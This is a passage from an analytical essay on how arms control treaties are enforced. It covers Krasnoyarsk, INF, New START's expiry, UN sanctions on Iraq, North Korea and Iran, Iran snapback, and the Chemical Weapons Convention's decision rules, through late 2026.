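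The change of Soviet leadership makes it hard to say how much the pressure achieved by itself. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. Koch and colleagues, who credit American firmness, accept that an older-style Soviet government might have held out longer. They also found no American response aimed specifically at the radar. The threat worked because Gorbachev wanted the next treaty, and a government with no interest in further agreements would have had much less to lose.

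### Soviet complaints and the lawful end of the ABM Treaty

The Soviet delegation argued in its *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) that the Thule and Fylingdales radars violated the same article as the Krasnoyarsk radar, because they were large phased-array warning radars outside American territory. The United States replied that it already had warning radars at both places when it signed the treaty and was only modernising them.

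Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union dismantled its radar while the United States kept both of its own. The cases were not identical, since Krasnoyarsk had no comparable prior claim under the treaty. But no court or neutral body ever compared them, and the Soviet Union, which wanted the next agreement more, made the concession. Enforcement was not symmetric, even between two states with similar arsenals.

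In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, so that it could build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. President Putin called the decision a mistake. The treaty ended in June 2002. The day after, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

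Russian officials have complained about this withdrawal ever since, and Putin cited it in 2018 when he presented a new generation of nuclear weapons. But it did not violate the treaty, which let either party leave on much the same grounds as the NPT does. A state that withdraws gives notice and releases both sides on a known date, while secret cheating keeps the other side bound. Only cheating gives the injured party a legal right to take countermeasures.

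Lawful withdrawal from a treaty can do more damage than a violation. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty but could not have defended the country against a missile attack, while the American withdrawal removed every limit on national missile defence. Russia had no claim to compensation. Both countries had the same right to leave, but it was worth more to the United States because it could afford to build the defences.

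The parties could also decide to overlook a breach. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, in effect an existing single-warhead missile carrying several warheads. START banned adding warheads to existing types, and Podvig and Woolf write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one. The United States chose not to pursue it, and the joint commission agreed that Russia could treat the RS-24 as a new type if it painted distinguishing marks on the launcher and attached a red box to the missile's container.

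### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles it covered. Inspections continued until May 2001, and after that each country had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

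In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, a charge it had raised privately the year before. The case was complicated because the treaty allowed tests of sea-launched and air-launched missiles, even from a fixed launcher on land. The Americans believed Russia had tested a missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile to a shorter range from a mobile one. If both tests used the same missile, deploying the mobile version violated the treaty. Russia apparently maintained that the missiles were different.

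The United States could not settle this point in public without revealing its intelligence, and it never released the evidence publicly. It waited until late 2017 to identify the missile as the Novator 9M729, and another year to explain publicly how Russia had tested it. It shared evidence with some NATO allies, and they supported the finding. The treaty's joint commission did not meet on the issue until late 2016. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, by contrast, everyone agreed on where the radar stood and which way it faced, and argued only about what this meant.

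Russia denied the charge and made three of its own. It objected to the intermediate-range missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests, and to American armed drones. It also argued that the Mk-41 launchers at American missile defence sites in Europe could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as Mk-41s do on ships. The United States rejected all three charges. Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 or 2001, so it did not invent them just to answer the 2014 accusation.

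The Obama administration asked Russia to admit and correct its violation of the INF Treaty, but had little to offer or withhold. Relations were already poor after Russia's annexation of Crimea, and Russia did not want a new arms treaty the way Gorbachev had wanted START. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian missile companies. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach, and two months later it gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

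Later that month the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41 launcher. The Pentagon said the missile defence sites in Europe had a different configuration, but the test lent some support to Russia's earlier complaint. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such missiles, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

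### What withdrawal costs the violator

William Schneider argued in 2014 that cheating suited Russia better than leaving the treaty. As long as the treaty lasted, he wrote in *Arms Control*, the United States complied while Russia built up its forces. On this view, withdrawal at least ended an arrangement that bound only one side. After the treaty ended, Krepon gave a less favourable assessment in Arms Control Wonk. He argued that because the United States withdrew first, the blame "could be spread around", and the Russian General Staff and the Pentagon could both pursue weapons that the treaty had forbidden.

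A small extension of the earlier inequality shows when each of them is right. Let F be the value to the violator of being free from the treaty's limits, and L the harm it suffers because the other side is free as well. The penalty from withdrawal is then

S = L − F

With the earlier figures (G = 30, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9), S must be more than about 41.7 to deter a violation. If the violator's own freedom is worth F = 20, its loss from the other side's rearmament, L, must be more than about 61.7. If F is greater than L, S is negative and the violator is better off after the penalty than before.

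A state will normally join a treaty of this kind only if L is greater than F, since otherwise it would do better without limits. Withdrawal therefore hurts a violator that still wants the treaty but may please one that has changed its mind. The Soviet Union still wanted the ABM Treaty in the 1980s. It feared American missile defences and had no comparable system ready to build, so L was high and F was low. Its offer to give up the radar's equipment in return for an American promise not to withdraw is strong evidence that it still valued the treaty.

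Russia's attitude to the INF Treaty was different. Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty before. Soviet generals had resented giving up missiles in Asia, where they faced China, which was free to build as many as it liked. F had probably grown a good deal since 1987.

A government in that position has reason to cheat and wait for the other side to withdraw, because withdrawing first brings political blame. Suppose that F = 40, L = 30 and the blame reduces its payoff by 15. If the government withdraws first, it ends up 5 worse off (40 − 30 − 15). If its violation provokes the other side into withdrawing, it avoids most of the blame and ends up as much as 10 better off.

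If the United States had stayed in the INF Treaty, it would have remained bound while Russia deployed the missile. American commanders also wanted similar missiles to counter China, so the United States might have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied. This makes the withdrawal harder to read as a penalty. If the United States would have left anyway, other states can learn little from the withdrawal about what happens to violators.

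When the parties are equals, the injured party can respond to a violation by withdrawing. But withdrawal also frees the violator from the treaty's limits, and the violator can usually make good use of that freedom, so F is likely to be high. The threat to withdraw is stronger if the injured party can expand its forces much faster or more cheaply than the violator.

### New START and what has followed it

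New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They inspected each other's bases and exchanged data on their forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western visa and flight restrictions would keep its inspectors out of the United States. It had also complained for years that it could not confirm American claims to have converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty.

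In early 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, because Russia had prevented inspections and had not convened the joint commission. The Heritage Foundation's *The Russians Aren’t Complying With the New START Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2023) reported this and asked President Biden much the same question that Iklé had asked in 1961: "what are you really going to do about it?"

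In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

The United States responded by ending its regular sharing of data on its forces. From June 2023 it also withheld updates on the location of missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. It described these steps as lawful countermeasures that it would reverse if Russia complied again. Each step withheld something that Russia was already withholding, so in Iklé's terms the response was restorative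 and not punitive. Russia lost information about American forces, a loss it had presumably accepted when it suspended the exchange, and it did not return to compliance.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty capped the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), and argued for a new treaty that included China. China has refused to join because its arsenal is much smaller.

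Trump said that Russia was "grossly" violating New START, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported. But the main reason his officials gave for not wanting an extension was that the treaty left out China, as well as Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The expiry was therefore not intended as much of a penalty, although it may have worked as one. Russia's offer suggests that it still saw some value in limiting American forces. In July 2026 its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that Washington wanted to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik translated the phrase in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). He apparently meant the stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles.

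Russian and American negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi in February 2026 that talks on a replacement should start soon, and the two countries restored a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. By late September the talks had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 20 October he called the lack of any legal framework extremely dangerous, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

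On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The declaration also upheld the immunity of state officials in international courts. Croucher (2026) argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that nearly every commitment in it either protected the three leaders from accountability or had little substance. Putin told reporters after the summit that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

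## Iraq, North Korea, South Korea and Iran, 1991–2026

Since 1991 the UN Security Council has issued binding orders against the nuclear programmes of three states: Iraq, North Korea and Iran. None had a veto, but they were treated differently because China and Russia partly protected North Korea and Iran, while no permanent member protected Iraq in 1991. South Korea also hid nuclear experiments from inspectors, but its case never reached the Council.

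### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying several ways of enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which must be a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a bomb.

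Iraq was under sanctions before it was found to have broken its arms control obligations. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, and in April the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres and any material it could use in nuclear weapons. The IAEA would oversee the nuclear disarmament, and a new UN Special Commission would oversee the rest. The ban on Iraqi exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

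In June inspectors caught Iraqi crews driving away equipment for enriching uranium, and soldiers fired warning shots. In July the IAEA Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in the agency's history. By then the sanctions had been in place for eleven months, and the inspectors already had powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement gives. They could enter any site without notice, take away documents and use helicopters and an American spy plane. The Special Commission oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

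Very little of this followed from the treaty itself. In the 1980s Iraq had committed a graver violation and gone almost unpunished. It had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans gas warfare, but from 1983 it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran on a large scale. UN investigators confirmed this, and the Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no penalty. Several permanent members were selling Iraq weapons, and the United States, which feared an Iranian victory, was giving it intelligence. Iraq lost this protection when it invaded Kuwait, and after losing the war it was too weak to turn inspectors away.

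Permanent members can also use the veto to keep sanctions in force. If sanctions have no end date, lifting them takes a new resolution, which one permanent member can block even if the other fourteen Council members support it. By the late 1990s Russia, France and China wanted to ease the sanctions on Iraq, but the United States and Britain did not. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that the Council should lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. That gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, since it could expect sanctions to continue whether or not it complied.

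The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 on the grounds that it still had forbidden weapons. Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them years earlier, and a long American search after the invasion found only old remnants. Iraq had received the heaviest penalty available after a false detection, and both invading governments could have vetoed any Security Council penalty for their mistake.

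### North Korea and the limits of Chinese and Russian protection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. North Korea refused to open these sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, with only China and Libya voting against.

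China opposed sanctions, so the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but negotiated instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Critics called this a reward for cheating, with some justification, but the freeze lasted eight years, and no later sanctions have achieved as much.

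The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again, but the Council took no action. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb.

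China and Russia voted for those sanctions, and for harsher ones as North Korea carried out five more tests. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and had capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. Few states have ever faced heavier sanctions, but China handled about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so their effect depended largely on how strictly Chinese customs officers enforced them. China also refused to cut off crude oil completely, because it feared that North Korea might collapse.

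In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over North Korea's missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, ending 14 years of monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The panel's last report had confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions (Kenyon, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, 2026), so Russia had used its veto to end an inquiry into its own conduct. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since taken over the monitoring outside the UN.

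North Korea is the only state that has joined the NPT, announced its withdrawal and built nuclear weapons. The military option that the United States considered in 1994 became far more dangerous once North Korea could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. A penalty for a nuclear violation is thus least dangerous to impose early, when the evidence is weakest and a false detection is most likely. China eventually stopped protecting North Korea, but only after the years when pressure had the best chance of working.

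### South Korea's experiments and India's exemption

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. Inspectors also found that South Korean scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. The government had declared neither experiment at the time, and it said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

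That November, the IAEA Board called the failure to report "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities "have not been significant" and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

The small scale of South Korea's experiments is a good argument for leniency. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. South Korea's enriched uranium contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of that, and its plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed. North Korea, by contrast, had a working reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. South Korea also reported the laser experiments itself and then cooperated. If the Board had punished it severely, other governments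 that had hidden past nuclear work would have had less reason to report it.

But the agency's statute sets no minimum quantity for a finding, and the Board had acted on less. In 1992 it reported Romania to the Security Council over about a tenth of a gram of plutonium, which the former communist government had separated in 1985. Romania, like South Korea, had come forward voluntarily, and the Board sent the report for information only, so no penalty followed. The Board could have treated South Korea the same way. South Korea had also been less open than its defenders implied, since it had refused earlier requests to visit its laser laboratories. In 2005 the Board was as lenient with Egypt, another American partner, over undeclared experiments as it had been with South Korea.

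The small quantities justify not imposing sanctions, but the Romanian precedent makes it hard to argue that they also justify not making a finding of noncompliance. South Korea's alliance with the United States probably helped it, although the evidence is circumstantial. Some American officials reportedly wanted a referral, partly so that Iran could not complain of a double standard, but there was no referral and Iran did complain. Iran's early laser and plutonium experiments had also involved tiny amounts, but the two cases were not equal, because Iran had concealed nuclear work for eighteen years and was building an enrichment plant meant for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

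India received favourable treatment of another kind. It had not joined the NPT, so its 1974 nuclear test did not break the treaty. But Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and considered the test a breach of India's promise to use the reactor peacefully. Exporting states then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards.

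In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from this rule. India agreed to put its civilian plants under safeguards and repeated its pledge not to test, but it kept its weapons and the plants that supply them. Non-nuclear members of the NPT had given up the bomb partly in exchange for nuclear trade, and India now had both the bomb and the trade. Supporters pointed out that the exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Pakistan had also stayed outside the treaty, and its leading nuclear scientist had sold enrichment technology abroad. It wanted similar terms but did not get them.

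### How snapback turned the veto round

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in early 2006. Over the next four years the Council adopted six resolutions on the programme, and Russia and China voted for all of them after negotiating milder terms.

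In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, under close inspection. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated after the Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto reimposing them.

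The solution was snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them suspended. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which has the deal attached, sets out the procedure:

1. A party that thinks another is breaking the deal takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has a final five.
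2. If the complaining state is still not satisfied and considers the breach significant, it may notify the Security Council.
3. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

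The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions, so inaction helps the accused state. Snapback reversed this by requiring the same vote to keep Iran's sanctions relief in place. Britain, France and the United States could each lodge a complaint and then veto the resolution that would have dismissed it. Russia and China could vote for relief but could not secure it. The Western members could also veto any decision "otherwise" in the last step.

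Snapback also removed the need for a compliance finding. The complaining state only had to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". No court or inspectorate had to agree, and the advisory board's opinion was not binding.

In the earlier example of deterrence, the finding, the decision and the execution each had a 37 per cent chance, so the expected penalty was only about 4, against a gain of 30. If a determined accuser can skip the finding and force the decision, only execution remains uncertain. Then q = 0.37 and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.37 × 100 = 29.6, more than seven times as high but still just short of the gain. The same short cut also makes it easier to punish a state on a false accusation.

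Iran counted as a party to the deal, so on paper it could notify the Council of another party's breach, but the only sanctions that could return were those on Iran. Its only practical remedy for such a breach was to stop keeping its own commitments, which exposed it to snapback.

Russia and China accepted the arrangement, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). They gave up their veto on only one subject, and only until 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. The resolution also stated that the deal set no precedent for any other state.

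### The American withdrawal and the attempt of 2020

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its own sanctions. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The American administration had promised in the deal not to reimpose these sanctions, and it had not used the dispute procedure to show that Iran was in breach.

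Leaving the deal did the United States little direct harm. The deal set no penalty for states that took back what they had promised, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt by the Security Council to add one. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but large firms left Iran anyway to keep their access to American banks and customers. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel to keep trade going, but it completed only one transaction. By mid-2019, Iran's oil exports had fallen by well over half.

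The indirect consequences were larger. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them one by one. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The United States had given up limits that were working and did not get the stricter agreement it wanted. It also found that it could no longer use snapback.

The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, when a UN embargo on arms sales to the country was about to expire. The Security Council had refused to extend the embargo, and only the Dominican Republic had supported the American draft. The United States then notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the fifteen members wrote to object that by leaving the deal, the United States had lost the right to restore the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly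 Forecast* (2020). The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, said he could take no further action without a consensus. The European governments shared the American concern about arms sales but thought the approach needlessly divisive, according to the United States Institute of Peace.

The American argument was stronger than this isolation suggests. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, Craft (2020), the American ambassador, pointed out that Resolution 2231 names the United States as a "JCPOA participant" and does not require a participant to be complying with the deal when it complains. Craft also argued that the deal was a political arrangement and not legally binding, so the United States had broken no obligation by leaving.

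The objection to this is an old legal principle that a party should not claim rights under an arrangement it has repudiated. Craft's second argument also favors Iran, though she did not draw that conclusion. If the limits in the deal were not binding, Iran did not break international law by exceeding them either. (Iran's separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA was binding.) Yet only Iran's non-performance could bring back sanctions that every UN member must apply.

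In September 2020 the United States declared that the UN sanctions on Iran had returned. Almost every other government acted as if they had not, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The United States thus lost a legal means of putting pressure on a weaker state, one of the few cases in which a permanent member of the Security Council was penalized for abandoning an arms control commitment.

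### The European snapback of 2025

By 2025 Iran had exceeded all the main limits in the deal. On 12 June that year, the IAEA Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in by striking nuclear sites. The fighting stopped on 24 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

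Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August (Dawn's *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass*). The resolution would expire in seven weeks, so they had to act then or lose the power permanently. They offered to postpone the matter if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia and China thought the agreement justified a delay, but France disagreed because Iran still would not say where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

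On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against. It fell five votes short, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months and lost by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian delegate's response: "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

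One of the three arguments Russia and China rely on is that the crisis began with the American withdrawal. This is largely true historically, since Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States left, but nothing in Resolution 2231 excuses a breach because another party broke the deal first.

Another argument is that Britain, France and Germany had broken the deal themselves. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Russia called them "chronic violators" at the September meeting. In October 2023 they had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift, citing Iran's own non-compliance. Most Council members had accepted a similar objection against the United States in 2020. But unlike the United States, the Europeans had never left the deal, and they kept the sanctions only after Iran exceeded the limits.

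The third argument, made in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, is that snapback has to start with a referral to the deal's dispute procedure. The deal's text gives this some support, because a complaining state must describe its efforts to exhaust that procedure. But the binding paragraph of Resolution 2231 requires only a notification, and the paragraph before it merely "encourages" the parties to use the procedure. Britain relied on that wording. The three governments also said they had started the procedure in January 2020, which Iran and Russia disputed.

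On balance, the European reading of the text seems better. The UN Secretariat also considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, and it has put the sanctions list back on its website, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, an account of a Council meeting in June 2026. No court has ruled on the question. Russia and China say that everything lapsed on 18 October 2025 and that Iran's nuclear programme is no longer the Council's business.

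### Restored sanctions without anyone to run them

The restored UN sanctions freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and target Iran's missile programme, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. The European Union also restored its own broader sanctions. These measures hurt Iran less than they would have in 2015, because American sanctions had already cut it off from most Western trade, and China, its largest oil customer, does not accept that the UN sanctions are in force.

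A committee of Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions, with help from a panel of experts. The committee had not met by September 2026, a year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The members had not agreed on a chair. In April 2026 the Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected them all. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 27 September, and the United States proposed extending it for another year.

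| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so the sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, since no veto applies to procedure |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel of experts for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Failed because Russia and China vetoed it |

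The last vote exposed a gap in snapback's design. Snapback restored the prohibitions with no end date, so Russia and China could not remove them. But it restored the panel for only one year, and renewing it took an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The American delegate said the panel would have "shined the light" on forbidden arms cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain added that Russia was receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. As with North Korea, a state suspected of breaking the sanctions could veto the renewal of the panel that would have investigated it.

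Snapback worked as its designers intended. It restored binding sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, China and Russia, which no other procedure in the Council's history had done. This was possible because both had given up their veto in advance, when they wanted a deal and did not expect to be the targets. No permanent member has accepted a comparable rule for its own conduct. Snapback also could not make anyone carry out the sanctions. Chinese refineries and Russian arms exporters answer to their own governments, which consider the sanctions void.

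France has said it will look for ways to enforce them, and one possibility is a monitoring group outside the UN like the one for North Korea. Such a group can publish evidence, but it has no authority over states that reject its findings.

### War, inspections and Iran's place in the treaty

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. The fighting again damaged nuclear sites. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war that gave them 60 days to reach a final agreement. The period ended on 17 August without an agreement, after new clashes, as Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported. In September the two governments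 were still in contact, partly through Qatari and Pakistani mediators.

The Security Council authorised neither campaign, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the strikes of June 2025 as illegal. The United States can veto any penalty for its own attacks, and also uses its veto to protect Israel. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council at least condemned the attack unanimously, though it imposed no penalty then either. Iran had been violating its safeguards obligations, but it was subject to inspection until the attacks began. A government without nuclear weapons could reasonably conclude that inspectors do not protect a country from being bombed, and that North Korea was wiser to finish its weapons first. It could also draw the opposite lesson, since Iran might have avoided both wars if it had not enriched uranium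 to a level for which it had no convincing civilian use.

Since the attacks, Iran has let IAEA inspectors into its undamaged power reactor at Bushehr but kept them out of the bombed sites, where it says that safe access is "materially impossible". The American delegate replied that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant over this refusal in June 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The 2006 referral had led to sanctions within the year, and Russia and China voted for them. This time both governments joined Iran in denying that the referral had any legal basis, and there is no snapback left to bypass their vetoes.

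The agency reported little change on 13 November 2026. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the first attacks, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which France's ambassador to the UN considers enough for about ten bombs. The agency does not know what happened to it. Later that month, Iran, China and Russia said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks ended and there were credible assurances against new ones, as the Hezbollah-run broadcaster Al-Manar reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

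Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November. On 23 November its foreign ministry said it had received no decision to withdraw (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Members of parliament have drafted and registered withdrawal bills, and a senior lawmaker said parliament would pass one quickly once the leadership decided (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, said the decision would depend on American behaviour. The foreign ministry's spokesman complained that the treaty's nuclear-armed members never have to account for their own arsenals (Mehr News's *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*). Withdrawal would end the safeguards agreement that the Board has found Iran to be breaking.

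## The Chemical Weapons Convention in practice, 1997–2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires every member, including the permanent members of the Security Council, to declare its chemical weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, exempts five countries from its central ban, so some of the unequal treatment under it follows from unequal duties. If powerful states still fare better under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the explanation must lie in how members enforce it.

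The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections. It has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel signed the Convention but did not ratify it. Domestic law has made members' duties slightly less equal than the Convention's text suggests. When the US Congress wrote the Convention into American law in 1998, it added two exceptions that the Convention does not provide for. It allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories.

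### Majority votes instead of a veto

The OPCW's inspectors belong to its Technical Secretariat, which collects facts. A 41-member Executive Council handles compliance day to day, and the Conference, where every member state has a vote, has the final say. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, finds the convention vague about who decides whether a state has complied. Trapp, who advised the negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, despite the American view that each government judges for itself.

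The Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, to make a substantive decision. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can block a finding, but no single member can. The Conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count.

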